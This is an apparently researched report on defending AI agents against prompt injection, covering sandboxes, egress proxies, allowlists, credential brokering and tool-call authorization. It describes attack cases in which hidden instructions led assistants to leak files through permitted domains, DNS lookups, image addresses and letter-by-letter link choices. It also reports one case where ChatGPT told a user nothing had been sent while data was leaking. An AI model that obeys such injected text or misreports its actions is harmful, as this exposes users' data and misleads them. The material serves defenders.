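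gVisor does not fit neatly into Wiz's categories, because it runs as a container but keeps hostile code away from the host's kernel. In gVisor's *Security Model*, the developers warn against assuming that virtualization makes a system more secure, since the simulated devices and supporting software can have serious flaws of their own. They have a product to defend, but a test by the security firm Trail of Bits supports them. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf virtual machine failed to hold a model built for security work, while Firecracker held in the same test. The tester thought the model might have got out of Firecracker too with more time.

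This was one tester with one model, but it matters for prompt injection because whoever hijacks an agent can also use its skills. An attacker who couldn't find a hypervisor flaw alone might get the model to look for one. Few attackers will try this, and the model may refuse. Still, for a model with strong hacking skills, an ordinary virtual machine no longer meets Wiz's condition that the boundary be well hardened. Trail of Bits recommends installing updates quickly, giving the agent as little access as possible, limiting how long it can run, and starting each job in a fresh environment. A fresh environment also removes anything an earlier attacker left behind.

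According to Marchand and colleagues, large providers already tend to use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agents and local developer tools rely on standard Docker containers. Many developers use no boundary. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and treats the result as anecdotal. The complaints he reports include having to set up tools and logins again inside the sandbox and finding it awkward to share files with it. A process sandbox that is on by default would probably prevent more harm for these users than a virtual machine they never install.

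### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 post describes a different boundary for each of three products. Willison welcomed the detail because vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

The first product is claude.ai, the chat service. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, Claude writes code to draw it. The service runs that code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and returns the result. The container's files last only for the session, and nothing runs on the user's computer. This suits people who want an answer without managing a sandbox, but Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot work directly on files on the user's computer.

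Here the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers isolated from one another. Before launch, the engineers concentrated on the newer software they had built around gVisor, because gVisor had withstood years of attack. Experience across the three products supported this choice, since the established sandboxing software held but a proxy Anthropic had written let data out through a permitted domain.

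Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Developers soon tired of the questions and paid less attention to them. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how it works:

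1. Claude chooses a command, and Claude Code starts it inside the sandbox. The same limits bind any further programs the command starts.
2. The operating system lets the command write inside the project folder and blocks changes elsewhere.
3. Network traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination against a list of approved domains and asks the developer about new ones.
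4. If the command tries to go beyond these limits, Claude Code notifies the developer, who can allow it or refuse.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's private keys, and without a file limit, it could change files outside the sandbox to gain network access. The sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so unless a developer blocks particular paths, the network limit may be all that stops the agent from sending out secrets.

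In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. It suits developers because it starts quickly, works with their existing tools and needs no container, and because they can usually judge whether an unusual command is reasonable. Its weakness is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can get a command run without it.

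Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic does not expect its users to understand shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that never depends on their judgement. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine, using the virtualization software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The user chooses a folder to share, and Cowork mounts it in the virtual machine along with a folder of Claude's own settings. Code in the virtual machine cannot see anything else on the user's disk, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. A hijacked Claude could still ruin files in a writable folder, so users should share as little as the task needs.

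### What changed when Cowork's agent loop moved

An agent loop is the software that sends the conversation to the model, receives the action the model chooses, carries it out and reports the result. In Cowork's first version, the loop ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so neither an injection nor a careless click could lead to one. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not respond.

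Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help the user fix it. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

That argument is convincing for code, but the loop also handles hostile text, and it now runs on the host. The virtual machine no longer protects the host from flaws in the loop or from tools the loop calls outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connectors installed on the user's machine, onto the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to reach other local programs, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators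 decide which to allow. An injected instruction that calls a connector could use whatever access that connector has, so reviewers need to examine each connector as well as the virtual machine.

### Protecting the software that enforces the limits

Many agent systems have a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's file and network requests, supplies credentials and keeps the logs. If the supervisor runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, an attacker who takes over that machine's kernel can switch off the checks and rewrite the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes running the supervisor in a separate virtual machine.

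Airlock uses a feature of some processors that keeps each virtual machine's memory private, even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk that it can use directly, so even an attacker with complete control of the agent's kernel would have to send a request to the supervisor's machine to open a file or contact a website. The supervisor's machine checks each request against the user's policy, either carries it out or refuses, and then records the decision.

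Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without the separation. Average completion time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%. Local work took a third longer, but users would notice this less because most of each run was spent waiting for the model. The 7% is approximate because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run and the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock. Moving large amounts of data would be noticeably slower, because throughput between the two machines was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in a single machine.

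No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates those features. They expect real hardware to be faster. They measured performance but not resistance to attack, so the case for Airlock's security rests on its design. Airlock protects the supervisor from the agent, but it does not make a permissive policy stricter.

### When the boundary has to begin

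Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in which it acted on a project's settings before the developer had answered. Those settings could start programs, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project and opened it in Claude Code could lose control of the machine before the model had done anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of one of these flaws at 8.7 out of 10.

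Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three problems with project settings that they reported to Anthropic, which fixed each within about two months:

| Reported | Fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning about what a project's settings can do |
| 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | MCP servers cannot start until the user approves them |
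| 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | Claude Code sends no requests to a model provider until the user trusts the folder |

Another researcher, Nizry, independently found flaws of the same kind and says in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had patched them by 16 December 2025. An earlier update had removed one risky step from the start-up sequence but left similar steps in place. The general fix is to load any setting that could run a command only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

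A boundary must be in place before the software reads any file that an outsider could have written. A sandbox around the commands Claude chooses cannot contain a program that Claude Code starts before Claude is involved. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections as they would a request from the internet. Reviewers can check this by listing everything the software reads or runs from startup and marking where the sandbox takes effect.

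Waiting for consent does not protect a developer who trusts the wrong project. Starting the whole tool inside a container or virtual machine would still limit the damage, provided no valuable folders or credentials were inside. The software that starts the sandbox also needs checking. According to its documentation, gVisor cannot help if a flaw in that software launches a container without it.

### Customers sharing a GPU machine

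Graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive, so cloud services often run several customers' containers on one machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects those containers to the GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a flaw in the toolkit with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious customer could have used it to take control of the machine, then read, steal or alter every other customer's data and AI models on it. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News (2025).

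The fix was to upgrade to the repaired versions, which The Hacker News gives as 1.17.8 for the toolkit and 25.3.1 for the GPU Operator, a program that installs the toolkit across many machines. Wiz lists Operator 25.3.1 as still affected, so administrators should confirm the version in NVIDIA's bulletin. Disconnecting a machine from the internet would not have been enough, because the danger came from containers that customers supplied.

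Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before. Wiz concluded that services should never rely on containers alone to separate customers and should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. Such a barrier is harder to add for GPU work than for ordinary programs. gVisor can run GPU work, but gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains that the sandbox passes driver operations to the host's drivers, so sandboxed code can again reach some of the host's most privileged software. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers. It also advises against letting sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them. Google's microVMs for the same service do not support GPUs.

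A provider whose customers bring their own GPU code may have to give each customer a separate machine, at least where the data is sensitive. Many agents don't need this, because only the model requires a GPU. The commands an agent runs, such as searching files or testing a web application, usually do not. The provider can run those commands in a microVM on an ordinary server and let the agent call the model over the network, so hostile code never runs on the GPU machine.

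## Restricting outbound network access

Even a sandbox that hostile code cannot escape can leak data, because the code may be free to send out anything the operator has put inside. Egress control limits the outbound connections a system may make. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why this helps, using two terms from conventional security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In data theft, the source is untrusted text and the sink is anything that carries data to a place the attacker can read. Without a sink, a hijacked model could still collect passwords from the machine but could not send them to the attacker.

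Sinks are also easier to remove than sources. An agent that reads email has to accept text from strangers, but it may not need to contact them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, writes that the route for sending data out is by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful.

### The routes a reviewer has to count

The simplest way for an agent to leak data is a direct web request. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a program that opens a page sends the site the page's full address, and sites commonly log those addresses. If injected text gets a model to open an address on the attacker's site that ends in a customer's name, the attacker can read the name in the log, even if the page is blank. Limiting an agent to reading web pages therefore doesn't stop it from sending data out.

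Leaks through rendered output are easier to miss. When a chat application displays an answer containing an image stored elsewhere, it fetches the image automatically, and the image's address can carry data in the same way. The request comes from the user's browser or app, so a network limit around the agent's sandbox does not block it. A link is somewhat safer because the user has to click it. But PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch link previews as soon as a message arrives, so an agent that replies through one of them can leak data without a click.

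An agent that can message or email outsiders can leak data to them. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison described in May 2026 how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through emails to the user's own inbox, which the agent could send without approval. The emails could contain external images, so opening one sent a request to another site. Microsoft's file storage can create download links that need no login, so leaking a link was enough to leak the file.

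Any form, storage service or API that the agent is allowed to contact could also leak data if outsiders can collect what the agent sends there.

Reviewers also have to check connections other than web traffic. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which translate a site's name into a numerical address. Those lookups could carry small pieces of data out and commands back in. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In the researchers' demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent an uploaded medical file anywhere while the researchers' server was receiving details from it. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a model's account of what left the system and should try each type of connection from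 inside the sandbox.

### How a default-deny network handles a request

Under default-deny networking, a system starts with no outside connections and the operator adds only those the task needs. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests, enforces the list. Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code describes an arrangement that works like this:

1. The operator starts the container or virtual machine without an external network interface, so direct connections fail.
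2. A single local channel connects the sandbox to the proxy.
3. A program in the sandbox sends its request through that channel and names the destination.
4. The proxy compares the destination with the allowlist and refuses anything that is not on it.
5. If the destination is on the list, the proxy adds any credentials the request needs and forwards it.
6. The proxy logs the request.

The first step matters because some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Those attempts would succeed on a system with an ordinary network connection, but they fail here. The same limit makes it harder for a hijacked agent to download malicious software.

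Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow a destination that isn't on its allowlist, instead of refusing it. In the version that Anthropic documented in 2025, the developer could also add the destination to the list permanently. A careless permanent approval would widen network access in every later session, but administrators can use a setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking the developer.

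Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic proxy can read only the hostname that the program supplies. Hostile code can sometimes name a permitted host and reach another one, a technique called domain fronting. Both Anthropic and Docker, which makes container software, warn about this. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the full address and the contents, but the operator must install and manage its certificate inside the sandbox. The proxy would also handle every secret in readable form, which makes it a valuable target.

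Operators can also limit the type of request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the settings for Codex, the company's coding agent. Developers can turn internet access off, or limit it to a list of domains and to the request methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information without uploading any. This restriction would stop an ordinary file upload, but a GET request can still carry data in its address.

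An allowlist also restricts only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, its domain list covers shell commands but not the built-in web fetch tool, MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands run without the sandbox if it cannot start, and Claude may retry a blocked command outside it, usually subject to approval. Each behaviour has its own setting to turn it off. A reviewer who read only the domain list could badly overestimate the protection. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox software.

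### How files left Claude Cowork through a permitted domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that an attacker could steal files from it. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine whose proxy allowed traffic to only a few domains. One was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, which was allowed because Cowork cannot work without calling Claude.

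In Anthropic's account of the attack, the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage service. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload because api.anthropic.com was on its list of permitted destinations.

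PromptArmor says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in claude.ai, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The firm's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. But in a separate test, an injection also got Opus 4.5, which is harder to hijack, to send out customer records.

Anthropic could not fix this by removing the domain, so it added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. If a hijacked Claude presents an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. The session's token belongs to the user, so it does not give access to the attacker's account. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material on the sender's behalf.

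The check has to happen in the virtual machine because the attacker's key is valid. An upload from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer's software, and only the virtual machine has the information to tell them apart. However, hostile code with full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with a proxy running there. Airlock addresses this problem.

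### What each allowlist entry permits

Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function it can reach at that address. They had previously treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and by listing api.anthropic.com, they also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account.

Willison's collection includes several other products with the same weakness, and PromptArmor warns about broad entries for cloud storage:

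| Permitted address | Where it was on a list, or why people add it | How data could reach an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| docs.google.com | Superhuman's email assistant could load images from it | Google Forms on the same domain stores data sent in a web address |
| *.my-salesforce-cms.com | Salesforce's Agentforce could load images from it | The domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| webhook.site | Google's Antigravity had it on its default list | Anyone can create a page there that records incoming requests |
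| *.amazonaws.com | Developers want to reach one storage folder | Any Amazon cloud customer can create an address that matches |

The Superhuman attack exposed dozens of emails, some with financial, legal or medical information. Superhuman fixed the problem. Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links its agent produces.

For each entry, a reviewer should ask whether a stranger could collect anything sent there. If so, the operator can often replace a wildcard with one exact hostname, tie requests to an account as Anthropic did, or give the agent a tool that performs only the operation it needs. The Salesforce case shows that a safe entry can become dangerous when a domain changes owners, so operators need to recheck ownership periodically.

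### Browsing without a short list of sites

An assistant that researches arbitrary questions cannot work from a short allowlist. OpenAI gives two further reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

Before ChatGPT loads a web address automatically, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in its index of public pages, which it compiles without access to users' conversations. An address that was already public probably does not contain one user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user. This check protects against leaking data through an address, but the page may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

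Anthropic used a related rule in Claude's chat application. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links. Paul built a site with links for each letter of the alphabet and obtained the user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to spell them out through the links it chose.

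This attack leaked information through the sequence of links Claude chose, so no single address contained the secret. Each choice among 26 links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, which is enough to encode one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten page visits. That is far too slow to steal a customer database but fast enough for a name or a short password. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages.

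A check against public addresses can leave a similar gap if the attacker's pages are in the index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests storing responses briefly or blocking repeat visits to an address within a session. Either measure would make it harder to reuse one page for each letter, though some data could still leak. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or may not apply it to new features.

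### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting with much stricter limits. OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, then extended it on 4 June to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

The mode turns off deep research, which investigates a question across many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. Users also cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own, and it may not show images in ordinary answers.

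ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only through cached copies of pages. A live request would reveal to the site's owner which address ChatGPT wanted, and that address could contain private data. When ChatGPT reads a cached copy, no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. Because the pages are cached, search results may be old or missing.

Connected apps are harder to restrict because some people need them for their work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page advises them against enabling any untrusted app, or any action that writes data where an attacker might see it. It describes reading through a trusted app as less risky because this leaves nothing for an attacker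 to find, but notes that sensitive data the app retrieves could still leak by another route.

OpenAI says the mode does not stop injected text from reaching ChatGPT. A cached page or an uploaded file can still contain hostile instructions, which may make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that data cannot leave, because enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques still pose a risk. The mode does not affect Codex's network access, and users of personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

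ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode remains available as an optional setting. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that Check Point had found a way around it through another ChatGPT feature, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

Willison welcomed the mode because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI model that an attacker could also fool. But he took its existence to imply that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks".

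By default, OpenAI relies first on training the model to refuse malicious instructions, which OpenAI says defeats most of the attacks it knows of. If the model is fooled, a further check is meant to detect outgoing private data, then block it or ask the user to confirm. Both measures help, but the first can fail often against a good attack. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack, written as a routine email about employee records, that worked half the time in testing.

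OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users". This is compatible with Willison's view, because OpenAI may be judging that most users are unlikely to face a determined attacker. The statement is less reassuring about attacks planted on public web pages, which can reach anyone whose assistant reads the page.

### Harm that needs no way out

Egress control, like the lethal trifecta test, does not address damage inside the system, such as deleted records. A hijacked agent with no outside connection can also give a wrong answer, which may be worse than a leak if a doctor or accountant acts on it.

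Payments are a harder case because they leave the system through a tool that the operator provided for that purpose. An egress proxy would let the request pass because the payment service is approved. OpenAI compares such an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and is sometimes lied to. Companies accept that some workers will be fooled, so they use separate software to cap the refunds each customer can receive. They must also cap total refunds, because with only a $50 limit per customer, an attacker with 200 accounts could take $10,000.

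### Who should accept the loss of usefulness

Restricting network access hinders some agents more than others, depending mostly on the task. An agent that matches invoices against orders may need only two internal systems and the model, so a short allowlist hardly limits it. A coding agent needs more access because it downloads third-party software packages. Codex offers a ready-made list of common sites for this, which saves work but includes sites that a particular project may never use. Restrictions hinder a research assistant most, because it needs to read pages that nobody listed in advance.

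Vendors leave much of this decision to their customers. Anthropic says that "not every deployment needs maximum security", and contrasts a developer on a laptop with a company that processes data for many customers. OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the trade-off is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk (quoted by Willison). OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features, including internet access in Codex, and lets users decide whether to use them.

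A developer's laptop is a weak example of a low-risk case because it may hold valuable credentials, like those Claude gave up in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Risk depends more on what the agent can read than on the size of the deployment. If the agent can read nothing worth stealing, open web access is reasonable. If it can read customer records or production credentials, the operator should start with no network access and require a reason for each connection it allows.

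How much an individual ChatGPT user loses by turning on Lockdown Mode also depends on their work. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries loses little, while someone following the day's news loses a great deal. A person who does both can turn it off for a single chat, but Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, so the unlocked chat may still have access to details remembered from a locked one.

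## Credentials and tool permissions

An egress proxy controls where an agent can send requests, but the service that receives a request controls what the sender may do there. The service checks the credential, a secret key or token that identifies the account making the request, and applies that account's permissions. The credential doesn't show whether the request began with the user or with text hidden in an email.

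### Whose access the agent uses

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees builds an assistant to answer questions about pay and holidays. The quickest design gives the assistant one service account, which belongs to the software and can read every employee's record, and relies on the model to show people only their own. If an employee asks for a summary of a document containing hidden instructions, the attacker who wrote them can use the assistant to access all 2,000 records. The database allows this because the account has permission to read them, and its log identifies only the assistant.

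The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give two examples of overly broad access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn against sharing one long-lived key among several agents, since a thief could then pose as any of them. They want each agent to have its own identity and keys, which makes logs more informative and lets an operator cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Separate identities and keys do not narrow what any agent can reach, so the operator has to choose a different kind of access to do that.

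| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Broad service account | The records of everyone the agent serves | One injected message exposes all users |
| The user's delegated access | Whatever that user can reach | Managers and administrators can reach a great deal |
| Short-lived token for one task | One kind of action on one resource, until the token expires | Someone has to work out what each task needs |

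With delegated access, the user logs in and authorises the agent. Services then treat the agent's requests as the user's. In the example, this cuts the exposure from 2,000 records to one for most employees but leaves it unchanged for the payroll manager.

A token for one task can be much narrower. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a fresh token for each action. Its sample rule for a bank allows one payment, within 30 seconds, by an agent that has already obtained permission to check the balance. The time limit mainly protects against tokens that someone steals or forgets to cancel. A hijacked agent can misuse a token as soon as it receives it, so the useful limits are those on the action itself.

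An access token can permit more than the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system issues a token that permits "sending mail", the mail service can check the token correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Several tokens may also together allow more than the user approved, even if each is properly limited. If an agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two others, each with a token for one purchase, the user may end up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record in which each agent reserves the purchase before making it.

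### Lowering privileges to match the author

In his NCSC post, David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. He credits this rule to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Consider an assistant that reads email from strangers. A stranger can put a message in the user's inbox and hope for a reply, but cannot search the user's mail, look at private appointments or move money. Under the rule, an assistant reading the stranger's message can't do these things either. It can still summarise or translate the message, or draft a reply from its contents for the user to check. The rule excludes many of the features that make people want such an assistant:

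- answering a question by looking through earlier correspondence
- suggesting meeting times from the user's private calendar
- forwarding an invoice to the accounts department, or paying it
- updating a customer's record when the customer writes with a new address
- filing or deleting messages according to what they contain

A model that reads messages from ten senders together should have only the privileges that all ten share. This makes even a daily email digest a problem, because none of the senders is allowed to read the others' mail. A strict design would summarise each message separately and use ordinary software to put the summaries on one page. An injection in one message could then distort that message's summary but not the other nine.

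The rule also requires identifying who wrote the text, who may not be the person who sent it. When a colleague forwards a customer's complaint, the assistant should drop to the customer's privileges. Senders can forge addresses, so a familiar name is weak evidence of who wrote the text. The privileges have to stay low for as long as the text remains in the model's context, since the model can act on an instruction several steps after reading it.

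The rule can forbid things the user has asked for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack. Alice could not read those emails herself, so the rule, read strictly, forbids the task. An operator who wants to allow it needs a finer control than one based only on who wrote the email.

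### Keeping keys where injected code cannot read them

An attacker who copies a credential can use it outside the agent's sandbox and logs, however narrow its permissions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of its hosted agent service in which Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. The attacker could then have used the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to those sessions.

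Anthropic considered relying on narrower tokens, but thought this would amount to a bet on what Claude could not do with limited access, and the models keep improving. It moved the tokens out of reach instead. For MCP connectors, a request now works as follows:

1. Claude asks to use a tool, and the request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox with a token that identifies the session.
2. The proxy uses the session token to find the matching credential in a vault, a separate store for secrets.
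3. The proxy attaches the credential, calls the outside service and returns the result.

For Git, which programmers use to store and share code, the service uses the project's access token to copy the project into the sandbox during set-up. It also configures the connection so that Claude can fetch and upload code without handling the token. A reviewer copying this arrangement should check where the token is stored, because in an ordinary Git set-up, a token included in the project's web address is saved in a text file that any program in the folder can read.

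This approach, called credential brokering, would have stopped the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials, provided the broker never returned the credentials. It does not stop injected code from using a credential through the proxy. For example, if a hijacked agent is allowed to upload code, it can upload malicious code, and the proxy will attach the right token to the request. However, the attacker still loses access when the session ends, and the operator can record or reject every request at the proxy.

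### Checking each tool call

Many systems do little to check individual tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but by default none checked the values the agent passed to those tools. An agent with permission to send email could therefore send it to anyone. The MCP standard covers logging in to a tool and broad categories of permission, but leaves checks on individual calls to the developer.

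Software outside the model can authorise each tool call. When the model proposes a payment, for example, the software checks the user the agent is working for, the tool requested, the amount and the payee against a written policy. It then either makes the call or returns an error, so the model can try another way. The check is deterministic, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result, however persuasive the text the model has read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the policy also limit how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent can pass to a helper.

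Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, has a language model write the policy for each request. The model uses the user's request and the list of tools to list the calls the task should need, before the agent has read any outside text. Progent blocks all other calls. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers more information, and an SMT solver, a program that tests logical statements, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise Progent applies it automatically. In the example with Alice's list, one of the user's emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, and adding one would need approval.

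*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between agents and tools, and checks it for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks sensitive changes after an agent has read untrusted outside content. Because the graph includes messages between agents, SEAgent can also stop a malicious search agent from asking a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks such calls by default.

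In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) borrows the accounting principle that nobody should approve their own request. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against a fixed policy, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records later. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes of the file that will run. Jing added these conditions after tests showed that an attacker could get a harmless script approved and then swap in another, or reuse an old approval.

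Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, which issues the 30-second payment tokens, also checks where important values came from, much as a system called CaMeL does. It refuses a payment if the payee's account number appears in a document the agent read but not in the user's request.

### What the tests measured

| System | Attack success, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
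| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% → 3.9% on ASB | Little change in its developers' tests; a clear drop in a later rerun |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | 39.1% → 0% on AgentDojo | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% on API-Bank |
| Separation of duties (Jing) | 98.3% → 7.7% of disguised dangerous commands | 88.9% of harmless tasks completed, against 100% |
| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | 45.6% → 5.1% with GPT-4o and 33.2% → 0% with GPT-5.4, on AgentDojo | Completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points |

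AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which injected text tries to hijack an agent during everyday tasks such as banking or booking travel. Jing's test begins later, when the agent has already proposed a dangerous command, so its 7.7% does not mean a worse result than Progent's 1.0%. Jing's test is closer to an isolation review, which assumes that the attacker already controls the model.

Progent's 1.0% rate comes from a test that approved every proposed policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore gave no protection in that test, and the low rate depended on the policy-writing model not being fooled. When a careful reviewer checked the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

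Progent's effect on ordinary tasks is less settled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran it on AgentDojo and found that it completed 68% of tasks without attacks, against about 81% for the unprotected agent. Its model-written policies often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments they had not been written to cover. Progent's attack success rate in the rerun was about the same as AgentCap's 5.1%, perhaps partly because the rerun restored two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a rival system, but a 13-point loss is large enough that operators should measure it on their own tasks before relying on the Progent developers' result.

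Ji and colleagues measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so their zero attack success rate is little help in estimating how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent would have blocked. A rule against sensitive actions after reading untrusted text stops many attacks, but it could also stop an agent from working through Alice's list. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would let an attacker's text get past the rule.

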